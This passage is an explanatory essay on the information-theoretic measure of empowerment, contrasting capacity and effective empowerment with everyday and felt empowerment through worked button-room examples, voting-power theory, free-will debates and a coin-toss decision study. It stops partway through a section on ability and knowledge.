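# Formal empowerment and the everyday sense of being empowered: must a choice be understood and chosen to count?

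## What does the formal measure of empowerment measure?

In information theory and artificial intelligence, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later perceives. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, a computer program or a person. Empowerment is zero when all the agent's actions lead to the same result, and it rises with the number of different results the agent can reliably bring about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire in England, introduced the measure in 2005. Researchers have since used it to steer simulated agents, to study how well people control a computer interface, and to train AI assistants.

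When social workers, doctors and development agencies speak of empowering someone, they usually mean that she gains control of her own life, so that she knows what she wants, knows how to get it, and makes the decision herself. The formal measure is a statistical relation between actions and outcomes, with no term for knowledge or decision. A person who presses unlabelled buttons at random can therefore score as high as one who knows exactly what she is doing. This raises an older question in philosophy, whether a choice must be understood and must be the chooser's own to count as power.

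### Origin and purpose

Designers of adaptive systems commonly give each system a utility function, a rule that scores situations so that it can prefer some to others. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv object that designers have to build and adjust a new one for each system and task. They wanted a single function that would serve any agent in any surroundings, with no task specified.

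Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv started from things that organisms seek. *Empowerment*, their companion paper of the same year, lists the sugar around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. Sugar gives the bacterium more time and so more places it can reach, status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities. Each is valuable because of the options it provides. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that good positions, on average, leave many moves open. But counting moves is too crude in general, because two actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication lines, can deal with both problems.

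The resulting rule, in the words of the first paper, is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate it with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle at hand, and they decide this without working through the futures in which they might need it. Being prepared is only an imperfect stand-in for doing well later. Salge and his co-authors point out that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state with few options, even if that is where somebody wants it to go.

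### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

A room has four buttons and four lamps, and each button always lights its own lamp. Let A be the button a person presses and S′ be what she sees next.

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. If the four lamps are equally likely to light, the entropy of S′ is 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. If one lamp is certain to light, it is 0. Conditional entropy, written H(S′|A), is the uncertainty about the lamp that remains, on average, for someone who knows which button went down. In this room it is 0, since the button settles the lamp.

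Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by knowing the other, and it is zero when the two are independent. If the person presses all four buttons equally often, the mutual information between button and lamp is 2 bits. If she presses one button half the time, another a quarter of the time and the last two an eighth of the time each, it falls to 1.75 bits, even though the wiring is the same. Mutual information therefore depends both on what the buttons do and on how often she presses each one.

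Channel capacity removes her habits from the calculation. Engineers use it for the most information that a line can carry between a sender and a receiver, and they find it by taking the largest mutual information over every possible pattern of sending. Klyubin and his colleagues treated the world as such a line. The agent "sends" by acting and "receives" by sensing, and its empowerment is the capacity of the line between the two:

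𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) is a way of acting, which assigns a probability to each available action. The quantity, called capacity empowerment here, is the largest mutual information between actions and later outcomes that any way of acting could produce in a given situation. An action can also be a whole sequence of steps, and then S′ is the sensor reading after the last step. The definition has stayed stable, and the 2025 primer *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives it in the same form.

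Salge and colleagues show that the formula simplifies when every action has one certain result. The uncertainty H(S′|A) is then zero, the maximum comes from making all reachable outcomes equally likely, and capacity empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. The four-button room has four outcomes, so its value is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If an electrician rewires it so that two buttons light the same lamp, three outcomes remain and the value is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Pressing the four buttons equally often would yield only 1.5 bits, because the shared lamp would light half the time. A person would reach 1.58 bits by pressing the two buttons for the shared lamp a sixth of the time each and the other two a third of the time each. If all four buttons light the same lamp, the value is log₂ 1 = 0.

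Unreliable buttons also lower the figure. In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) give the example of a pop-up window with "OK" and "Cancel" buttons that a user presses equally often. If each button always produces its own distinct result, the mutual information is 1 bit. If one of the buttons produces the other's result one time in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.76 bits. If each button produces either result with equal probability, the mutual information and the capacity are both zero, because the choice of button makes no difference to the result, even though the user still has two buttons to choose between.

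Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, obtained a similar series of values for an agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent can go left, go right, or visit a cue. One arm, chosen at random, holds cheese and the other an electric shock, and the cue reveals which is which. Before the agent visits the cue, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the three actions count as two and empowerment is 1 bit. Afterwards, all three actions have different expected results, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. An agent that enters an arm without visiting the cue gets stuck there and receives the same thing whatever it does next, so its empowerment is 0 bits. These values are calculated from the agent's beliefs about the maze, which the researchers had set to match the truth, so the example doesn't cover mistaken beliefs.

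### Outcomes that the agent can perceive

S′ is a sensor reading, so an action's effect counts towards an agent's empowerment only if the agent can perceive it. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions are the same if the outcome is just the page that lies open, but they differ if it includes the sight and feel of the moving hand. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to her empowerment.

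In an early simulation, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an unlimited grid, where it could move to one of four neighbouring squares or stay put at each step. It could reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. Near the box, empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now control the box's final position as well as its own. When they left the box in the world but stopped the agent from sensing it, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere.

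In the four-button room, the lamps count only if the person can tell them apart. If they are behind a wall, her capacity empowerment is zero. But if S′ also includes the feel of the button under her finger, she has 2 bits even when every lamp is broken. The number therefore depends on what someone decides to include in S′. Wilson and colleagues encountered this problem with a standard software version of their maze, which records position, reward and context separately and so yields 24 different observations. Each action has its own set of observations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step, before the agent has learned anything about the cheese.

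The measure requires only that an agent perceive its effects, not that it understand them. A person who has never seen the room before, and who is surprised by whichever lamp comes on, still perceives four different outcomes, which is enough for 2 bits. Several later versions of the measure do not require even perception and use the state of the world in place of a sensor reading.

### Influence and correlation

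Mutual information is symmetric, so you can learn as much about the lamp from the button as about the button from the lamp. A high value therefore does not show that one caused the other. Suppose the buttons are disconnected and a timer lights the lamps. Someone who has the timetable presses the matching button just before each lamp comes on, so button and lamp always match in the record. The mutual information in that record can be 2 bits even though she has no influence on the lamps.

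Both of the 2005 papers stress that capacity is different in this respect. Calculating it requires complete control over the action, so it measures only the influence of action on outcome. An experimenter would set the buttons independently of the timetable and see whether the lamps followed. They would not, so the capacity would be zero. Salge and colleagues, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, say that the relevant probabilities are those that result from intervening on the action, and that an analyst who has only observations must first rule out common causes and reverse influence.

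The same requirement means that the measure leaves out how the agent chooses. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) deliberately disregard what an agent does so that they can measure what it could do. They compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of the body that remains, with its actions selected purely at random. The earlier papers describe an agent with "free will", meaning only that its actions do not depend on the state of the system. Wilson and colleagues call this the free choice assumption and borrow an example from Polani, one of their co-authors. A footballer with the ball has great potential influence over where it goes next, but in front of an open goal his wish to score leaves him a single option. Capacity empowerment measures his potential influence and does not take into account his wish to score.

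The measure leaves out goals for the same reason. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) write that goals are "completely absent" from it, and they distinguish having influence from being able to attain one's goals. They use the way of acting that achieves the maximum to score a situation, and do not claim that any human would act that way.

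Influence of this kind can still matter a good deal to people who have goals. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith had twelve people steer a simulated car along a moving road on a phone, with three possible actions and varying amounts of noise and delay. Capacity was about 1.58, 0.49 and 0.06 bits in the three conditions. Participants spent the least time off the road in the first condition, and nine of the twelve liked it best. But all of them had practised with the controls beforehand and knew they were supposed to stay on the road. The experiment therefore supports a link between capacity and success for people who have a clear aim and know how to use the controls, but it doesn't show how useful the same capacity would be to someone who lacks either the aim or the knowledge.

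### Effective empowerment

A second version of the measure puts the person's behaviour back. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted to train an AI assistant to increase a human's influence without first working out what the human wanted. They could observe how people acted, but they had no samples of all the ways in which people might have acted, so they dropped the maximum. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later outcomes under the way the person in fact acts. Their full formula adds it up over time:

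𝓔 = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the human's action at step t, sₜ is the state of the world then, s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and γ is a number below 1 that gives distant steps less weight. The outer E averages over possible outcomes, given how the human and the assistant behave.

For a single press in the four-button room, effective empowerment reduces to I(A; S′), with the person's real habits in place of p(a). As long as no hidden common cause drives both her presses and the lamps, it cannot exceed capacity empowerment, because her real behaviour is then one of the ways of acting over which the maximum is taken. It depends on how much she varies her presses, whatever her reason. Because it is plain mutual information, it also has the timetable problem. With dead buttons and a timer, effective empowerment can be 2 bits although the capacity is zero, and the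 false 2 bits disappear only if the recorded state sₜ includes the timetable.

### Everyday and felt empowerment

The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* describes *empowerment* as giving somebody more control over their own life or situation. *Measuring Empowerment in Practice* (Alsop and Heinsohn 2005), a World Bank working paper from the same year as the formal measure, defines it more exactly as the capacity to turn choices into desired actions and outcomes. This capacity depends on the person's agency, meaning her ability to envisage options and choose among them, and on the laws, rules and customs around her. The paper describes a farmer in India who decided to borrow money for an irrigation system. His choice was well informed and made economic sense, but he could not read, and the loan required twenty forms, all his land as security and a lawyer. The formal measure could in principle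 capture that obstacle, as an action without its usual effect, but it cannot capture whether the choice was informed.

Other writers include knowledge and personal aims in the definition. *Smartphones, citizen science, and the fight against gender-based violence in rural Tanzania* (Klein, Kostkova and colleagues, 2025) is based on a model by the psychologists Cattaneo and Chapman, in which a person has goals that matter to her, believes in her ability, knows how to reach her goals, has the skills, acts, and sees a result. The researchers evaluated a project that gave smartphones and training to village volunteers, most of them women. A smartphone lets its owner do many more things, but the volunteers used theirs mainly for entertainment and keeping in touch, and the researchers found only a weak link between having the phone and being empowered. In what follows, everyday empowerment means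 being able to bring about what one wants, knowing how, and choosing it oneself.

Felt empowerment is the feeling or belief that one is in control, whether or not one is. Psychologists study one form of it as the sense of agency, which *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) describes as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, outside events, as when a person flips a switch and feels that she made the room bright. Workplace researchers study "psychological empowerment", a set of four beliefs that *How psychological empowerment impacts task performance* (2022) lists as meaning, self-determination, competence and impact. Skinner's *A guide to constructs of control* (1996) sorted more than a hundred terms using two basic distinctions, one of which was between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Some writers don't count the belief alone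 as empowerment. Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Empowerment* follows Cattaneo and Chapman in holding that greater confidence without a real change in one's life is not empowerment.

### Six people in the same room

Six imaginary people illustrate the differences between these meanings. Each stands in the original four-button room, where every button lights its own lamp.

- The informed chooser knows which button lights which lamp and presses the one for the lamp she wants, and her wishes vary.
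- The coin-flipper knows what the buttons do but lets chance pick one, whatever she wants.
- The uninformed chooser wants a particular lamp but has no idea which button lights it, so she presses any.
- The misinformed chooser relies on labels that somebody has swapped, and she never gets the lamp she wants.
- The single-minded chooser knows the buttons and always wants, and always lights, the same lamp.
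- The manipulated chooser knows the buttons and gets the lamp she wants, but someone else has planted the wish.

The room's capacity empowerment is 2 bits for each of the six people, because nothing in the formula changes when one person replaces another. Do all six have the same power?

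## Does a person who acts at random have control?

On either version of the formal measure, a person who acts at random can have the highest score that her situation allows. The coin-flipper has the same 2 bits of capacity as anyone else in the room, and her effective empowerment can be just as high, because coin flips can vary her actions as much as any set of wishes could. The single-minded chooser scores lowest, with an effective empowerment of 0 bits, because she always lights the one lamp she wants.

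### The entropy limit

Because mutual information is symmetric, there is a second way to write it, which Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, sets beside the usual one:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A|S′)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, and H(A|S′) is the uncertainty about which button she pressed that remains after someone sees the lamp. H(A|S′) cannot be negative, so the mutual information, and therefore her effective empowerment, cannot exceed H(A), however many lamps the room has. In the four-button room, each lamp shows which button she pressed, so H(A|S′) is 0 and her effective empowerment equals H(A).

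| | Capacity empowerment | Effective empowerment | How often she lights the lamp she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed chooser who wants each lamp equally often | 2 bits | 2 bits | Always |
| Coin-flipper who tosses a fair coin twice per press | 2 bits | 2 bits | One time in four |
| Single-minded chooser | 2 bits | 0 bits | Always |

If the informed chooser has a favourite lamp, she has less effective empowerment than the coin-flipper, even though she always gets what she wants. If her wishes are spread as unevenly as the presses in the earlier example, her effective empowerment is 1.75 bits.

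Her score also depends on what an observer records. The formula in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compares actions within a given state of the world. If the recorded state covers only the buttons and lamps, her presses vary and she has 2 bits. If it also includes her current wish, which determines the button she presses, her presses no longer vary within a state and her effective empowerment falls to 0. The coin-flipper still has 2 bits, because her wish doesn't affect her press. Recording what each woman wants therefore gives the coin-flipper the higher score, unless the analyst splits the measure into a part due to wishes and a part due to noise.

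*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) uses the same equation. It describes maximising empowerment as making actions as varied as possible while keeping them "rational", which here means reliably related to what the agent observes. A person who flips a coin to decide which button to press can meet both conditions, provided that the buttons work.

Acting at random can still give a low score. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If the agent picks among all 100 with equal probability, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the agent rarely takes the one action that has a different result. The capacity is 1 bit, which the agent would reach by taking that action half the time. The paper gives this as a reason to prefer capacity, since an analyst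 who assumed evenly random behaviour would overlook that the agent has two real options.

### Being in control and exerting control

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the two versions with a hiker. A hiker on a peak from which many trails descend is "being in control", while one who sets off down a trail is "actively exerting control". The paper calls capacity empowerment "potential empowerment" and credits an earlier researcher, Capdepuy, with distinguishing it from the influence an agent actually exerts. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes potential empowerment as a rating of a state and effective empowerment as a rating of a set of ways of behaving from that state.

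The mathematical definition fits the hiker less well than the verbal one does. Ji and colleagues give the agent a set of "skills", or ways of behaving, and calculate effective empowerment as if the agent chose one at random, with equal probability. By this measure, the hiker who exerts the most control is one who picks a trail at random. A hiker who loves one view and takes the trail to it every morning has an effective empowerment of 0.

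Some papers use the name of one version for the other. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), two agents sit in separate locked rooms and only one has a key. The paper says the agent with the key has more "effective empowerment", even if it never chooses to leave. But an unused key adds nothing to the mutual information under the agent's real behaviour, though it does add to capacity, which Belikov describes as a property of the state, the workings of the environment and the available actions, "not of our policy" (the agent's way of acting).

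Wilson and colleagues call the capacity version "potential empowerment" and use "actual empowerment" for what is left once an agent's goals have narrowed its behaviour. Polani's footballer in front of an open goal has plenty of potential empowerment but very little actual empowerment. In their maze, an agent that loves cheese always visits the cue and then walks to the arm with the cheese. Its actual empowerment is always 0 because it never does anything else, though it could. An agent that picked at random among the three actions after seeing the cue would have about 1.585 bits of actual empowerment, and would walk into the electric shock a third of the time.

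These zeros measure predictability. The footballer's shot is easy to predict because he wants to score and knows how, and most people would call that control. He could also hit the corner flag if he wanted to. Wilson and colleagues consider actual empowerment too narrow for their purposes and use potential empowerment instead. They would ideally measure "true empowerment", which is what an agent can actually do given its goals and any mistaken beliefs, but they have no working definition of it.

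A defender of effective empowerment could say that few people want only one thing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a connection between effective empowerment and how well a human does by her own standards. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world, whether they belong to one person whose aims change or to a population of people with different aims. This assumption suits an assistant that has to serve many strangers, but it excludes a person who wants only one thing.

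### Motion and outside causes

A random process can also make something without control look like an agent. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) defines agency as making a difference, which requires at least two available courses of action that lead to measurably different futures. The paper includes two checks against false positives.

One check uses a system that changes from step to step but allows only one action. This leaves no choice to transmit, so the capacity is 0 bits over one, two or three steps. In the other check, a "schedule trap", an outside schedule with two possible values fixes what happens next, and the agent's own actions have no effect. The calculation yields 1 bit of empowerment if the analyst labels the schedule as the agent's action, and 0 if the analyst treats it as part of the surroundings.

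Calculating a capacity removes the timetable's false influence in the four-button room, but it does not prevent the labelling mistake in Tsiokos's trap. Suppose a circuit tosses an electronic coin and lights a lamp accordingly, while a woman in the room watches. Counting the tosses as her actions would be the same mistake, and would credit her with 2 bits of control she does not have. The coin-flipper's case is different because the lamp depends on which button she presses, and she can press another.

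Randomness can also enter after the action. Tsiokos simulated an agent on a ring at three skill levels, with its moves slipping less often at each higher level. Median capacity over two steps rose with skill from about 0.73 bits to 1.00 and then 1.34. Noise between the action and the outcome therefore reduces empowerment, whereas choosing the action at random leaves capacity unchanged and can raise effective empowerment to its maximum.

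### Voting power as a parallel

Defenders of the formal measure usually argue that capacity depends on a person's position, not on what they do in it. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment is the ability "to *potentially* change" the future, and add that the agent need not be changing it. On this view, someone who picks buttons by flipping a coin has the same capacity as someone who makes an informed choice, because both have the same working buttons available.

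Political scientists use a similar idea to measure the power of voters. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* defines the Penrose–Banzhaf measure as the proportion of all possible combinations of votes in which a voter is decisive, meaning that changing her vote would change the result. This can differ greatly from her share of the votes. If one party holds 60% of the votes under majority rule, parties with 30% and 10% are never decisive, so they have no power by this measure. Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

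Counting every combination of votes equally treats the voters as if each tossed a fair coin. With three voters and majority rule, a voter decides the result when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so her power is 1/2. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, writes power as the probability that the motion passes if she votes yes, minus the probability that it passes if she votes no. Here that is 3/4 − 1/4, which is also 1/2.

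Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, cite a theorem of Penrose's that connects power with success. If β′ is a voter's power, the probability that the result agrees with her vote is

p = (1 + β′)/2

One of three voters gets the result she votes for with probability p = 3/4, and her vote and the result share about 0.19 bits of mutual information. For a voter whose ballot is never counted, p is still 1/2, because the result matches her vote half the time by luck.

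*Voting power* (2010) applies information theory to elections. It defines a voter's "informativeness" as the average amount by which learning her vote alone reduces uncertainty about the result, which is 0.19 bits in this example. Her "control" is the average uncertainty about the result that remains once everybody else has voted. Here it is 0.5 bits, because a full bit remains when the others disagree and nothing remains when they agree. Control is also her average capacity empowerment if she can see the other votes before casting her own.

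The Penrose–Banzhaf measure depends on the other voters' coin flips but not on the voter's own. She is decisive whenever the other two disagree, even if she votes yes on every motion. Like capacity, the measure would therefore give the coin-flipper and the single-minded chooser the same score.

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) reject the standard measures of voting power as descriptions of elections because real voters do not vote at random. If they did, the chance of casting the decisive vote among n voters would shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Using results from elections in the United States and Europe, Gelman and colleagues found that it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. A vote in an electorate a hundred times larger is therefore about a hundred times less likely to be decisive, whereas random voting would make it only ten times less likely.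 Elections in large places are close less often than random voting predicts, so the standard measures overstate the power of people who vote there. Under random voting, it would be fair to give a region's representatives voting weight in proportion to the square root of its population. Based on real election results, weight in proportion to population is basically fair.

Felsenthal and Machover had already answered an earlier form of this complaint. Garrett and Tsebelis had argued that such measures are useless for the European Union because they leave out what governments want. Felsenthal and Machover agree that the measures leave this out, and say that they should, because someone designing a constitution should not fit it to the present governments' preferences and alliances, which change. The measures rate a voting rule "as an empty shell", almost the same phrase that Klyubin and his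 colleagues later used for an agent's body without its controller. Felsenthal and Machover assume that voters judge each motion on its merits, and the coins stand for what the designer does not know about the voters. To study who has influence now, they recommend adding information about preferences to the same model, using the measure for the bare rule as a benchmark.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. The exchange supports using capacity to compare positions, such as two voting rules or two control panels. It also shows that a position can't be separated from other people's behaviour when they help produce the outcome. Capacity depends on the probability of each outcome given each action, and in such cases those probabilities must reflect how those people actually act. For example, the capacity of an employee whose requests go to a manager depends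 on how the manager responds. The problem does not arise in the four-button room, because its wiring is fixed.

The defence also has a drawback, because if capacity describes only the coin-flipper's position, it cannot be evidence that the coin-flipper is exercising control.

### Luck and free choice

Philosophers of free will have long debated whether chance can be part of control. Libertarians, in this debate, hold that people sometimes choose freely and that a free choice cannot be fully determined by what came before it. The luck objection is that an undetermined choice would be a matter of chance, and so not under the chooser's control.

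Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, gave a well-known version in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000). Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and she tells the truth. Suppose that God rewinds the universe to a minute before her decision a thousand times, and lets it run forward each time. If her choice is undetermined, she will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others, and the proportions will settle, perhaps at about half and half. Someone who watched all the replays would expect that the next could go either way, like a coin toss, and would find it hard to say that Alice controls which way it goes. Alfred Mele, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), compares two possible worlds that are exactly alike, including in the agent's powers, character and reasons, until the moment of decision. In one she decides to do the right thing and in the other she doesn't. Since nothing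 beforehand differs between the worlds, the difference between the decisions seems to be just luck.

Like van Inwagen's replays, the formula for effective empowerment holds the present state fixed and measures how much the action still varies. If the recorded state contained everything about Alice, including her reasons, her effective empowerment could be above zero only if her choice were undetermined. It would then measure the variation that counts as a lack of control under the luck objection. Real records are never complete, so in practice the variation in the data combines any undetermined choice with the effects of wishes and circumstances that nobody recorded.

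Robert Kane defended libertarians against the luck objection with the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and help but also wants to get to her meeting, and she is trying to make both choices at once. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for a reason she had. Chance affects which effort succeeds, but it does not follow that the result merely happened to her. Critics answer that this explains why either decision would be hers, but not how she controls which one she makes. Mele suggests that a libertarian could accept some luck in each decision and point out that people shape the odds over time, since someone who practises honesty becomes less likely to lie.

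Compatibilists, who think free choice can exist in a fully determined world, do not need the element of chance. *The Act of Choice* gives a compatibilist account of why choice can still feel open. A person's prior beliefs and desires often do not determine what she will do, because she cannot work out which option is best. She then has to choose in order to act at all. The paper distinguishes this from picking at random, because people often use abilities in choosing that random picking does not require.

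Kane's account and the compatibilist one both require the chooser's reasons to bear on what she does. Alice has a reason to lie and a reason to tell the truth, and acts on one of them. When the coin-flipper wants the red lamp but the coin lands on the side for the blue one, her only reason to light the blue lamp is the result of the toss. The luck objection threatens Alice's control only if her choice resembles the coin-flipper's, so both sides of the debate assume that a coin toss is not itself an exercise of control over its result.

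### Picking and choosing

Acting at random is sensible when a person has no reason to prefer one option to another. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used *choosing* for taking an option because one prefers it to the others, and *picking* for taking one when one prefers them all equally. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* gives the example of a shopper who wants a can of soup and faces a row of identical cans. She just takes one. If she insisted on a reason for taking that can over its neighbour, she would be unable to take any.

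People can pick even when their preferences are not equal. A person in front of unmarked doors may care a lot about what is behind them and still have no basis for preferring one door. The uninformed chooser likewise picks among the buttons although she is not indifferent among the lamps. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses another kind of case, in which there are good reasons for each of several options but those reasons don't settle which to take.

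Picking can score high on the formal measure. If a sensor recorded which of four identical cans the shopper took home, her effective empowerment over a series of shopping trips could be 2 bits. She determines which can leaves the shelf, but it makes no difference to her which one, and the 2 bits don't measure whether she can get the soup she likes.

The coin-flipper's case is different because she wants a particular lamp and knows which button lights it, so she has a reason to press that one. *The Concept of Picking* separates picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss, and argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, though each can be just as desirable in the right circumstances. A person who overrides her own preference with a coin needs a reason for using the coin. A parent with one spare ticket and two children may toss for it because that is fair, even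 though she would rather take the elder. A footballer taking a penalty may choose to let a coin select the corner because he wants to score, and being unpredictable helps when the goalkeeper knows his favourite corner.

For the largest decisions, weighing preferences may be harder for a different reason. Ullmann-Margalit later used "opting" to mean making a decision likely to change a person's beliefs and values so much that she "emerges from it a different person". Her earlier preferences may then be a poor guide to how she will judge the result.

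### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) studied people who let a coin toss influence decisions of this size. In January 2013 he opened a website for people struggling with a decision. Visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, answered a short survey and watched a simulated coin toss. In most cases heads meant making the change and tails meant keeping things as they were. Levitt asked users to follow the result for at least two months, and surveyed them two and six months after the toss. About 30% also named a friend or relative who could confirm what they had done. The site recorded 22,511 usable tosses in roughly a year, including 2,186 about quitting a job.

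The coin influenced people's decisions but did not determine them. After two months, about 63% of respondents had done what it indicated, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those who got tails. The match was only 56% for decisions that Levitt classed as important, and the coin had no effect on whether people moved house. Even among people who had been certain that they would make the change, about 80% made it after heads and fewer than half after tails.

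By the formal measure, a 63% match between the toss and the later action amounts to only about 0.05 bits of shared information, compared with 2 bits for the coin-flipper's tosses and presses. Most of Levitt's participants had consulted a coin but remained free to ignore it.

Levitt then used the tosses to estimate whether changes made people happier. People who quit their jobs differ in many ways from those who stay, but the heads and tails groups differ only by chance. If the coin affects happiness only by affecting what people do, comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the change. After two months there was no clear effect. After six months, making a change raised happiness by about half a point on a ten-point scale. The whole gain came from important decisions, for which the effect was about one standard deviation. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021), the journal version, adds that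 people whom the coin told to make an important change were also more satisfied with their decisions. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes.

Most participants came through *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular books and podcast. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to toss a coin over matters as serious as their marriages. Only 8,159 surveys came back at six months, and people who had obeyed the coin were more likely to respond, so the estimate of the coin's influence is probably too high. Levitt sees less reason to suspect a strong bias in the results on happiness. Those results apply only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, for whom a toss is close to picking. A little randomness seems to have helped these people reach something they were glad of, but the study doesn't support tossing a coin against a clear preference.

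### Randomness a person chooses and randomness that befalls her

Imagine a woman in the four-button room whose hand shakes so badly that her finger lands on a random button, whichever one she aims at. Nobody could tell her from the coin-flipper by looking at a record of which buttons were pressed and which lamps lit, because both press every button equally often and every press lights its lamp. If the action A is the button pressed, each of them has 2 bits of capacity empowerment and 2 bits of effective empowerment.

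The two women's capacities differ if A is what each woman decides to do. The woman with the tremor can decide on any of the four buttons without affecting the lamp, so her capacity is 0. The coin-flipper could decide at any moment to put the coin away and light the red lamp by pressing its button, so her capacity is still 2 bits. Capacity can therefore distinguish randomness a person chooses from randomness that happens to her, provided that the analyst defines the action as her decision. Tsiokos's rule that an action must be something the agent can really control leads to the same conclusion.

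Effective empowerment cannot separate the coin-flipper from the woman with the tremor in this way. The coin-flipper always makes the same decision, to do what the coin shows. The entropy of her decisions is 0, so her effective empowerment is also 0, the same as for the woman with the tremor. When the decision counts as the action instead of the finger movement, the coin-flipper's score drops from the highest to the lowest, even though she does nothing differently.

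A person can also choose randomness once and then be unable to take the choice back. If the coin-flipper hires a guard to hold her hand to whatever button the coin selects, her capacity at the moment of hiring includes every lamp she could have lit instead. Once the guard takes hold, her capacity is 0, and the later tosses happen to her much as the tremor does, although she chose the arrangement. Without a guard, she can still choose at every press, and each time she chooses to leave the matter to chance. She controls how the lamp is selected, but the result does not depend on which lamp she wants, and three times in four it is the wrong one.

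## Can people have power they do not know about?

The uninformed chooser has four working buttons, but she doesn't know which one lights the lamp she wants. Philosophers often discuss this problem using the example of a safe. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) takes its version from an earlier paper by Erik Carlson. Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She can dial 448-961-5237, which would open it, yet most people would say that she can't open the safe.

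### The locked safe

Schwarz thinks "Maisy can open the safe" is true in one sense and false in another. She can open it *effectively*, because she could decide to dial 448-961-5237 and that would open it, but she can't open it *transparently*, because she doesn't know which decision would open it.

The weaker meaning is easy to overlook here, since almost anyone can turn a dial. It is more noticeable in another of Schwarz's examples. Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata, but he doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. It seems acceptable to say either that Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece or that he can't. When people say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they mean this only in the weaker sense, because nobody supposes that he can choose to finish in exactly that time.

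The stronger sense of "can" matters for obligation. Suppose Maisy could prevent a tragedy by opening the safe. People ordinarily ought to prevent a tragedy if they can do so with little sacrifice, and Maisy knows that some number she could dial would work. But nobody would blame her for leaving the safe shut. She lacks "neither skill nor opportunity, but plain old information," and advice to open the safe would not help her decide what to dial. Schwarz therefore concludes that what people ought to do depends on what they can do in the stronger sense.

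If the only outcomes are an open safe and a shut one, Maisy and the owner who knows the combination each have a capacity empowerment of 1 bit. If Maisy dials ten digits at random, only one number in ten billion works, so the mutual information, and hence her effective empowerment, is about 3.5 billionths of a bit. The uninformed chooser gets 2 bits from pressing at random because each of her buttons has a different result, whereas nearly all of Maisy's numbers leave the safe shut. An owner who dialled at random would get the same low figure as Maisy, so the figure does not measure her ignorance.

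### Possibility, trying and knowing how

On one standard account, a person can do something if her doing it is compatible with the relevant facts about her and her surroundings, so Maisy can open the safe. On another, which goes back to David Hume, a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Maisy can't open the safe in this sense, because she would almost certainly fail.

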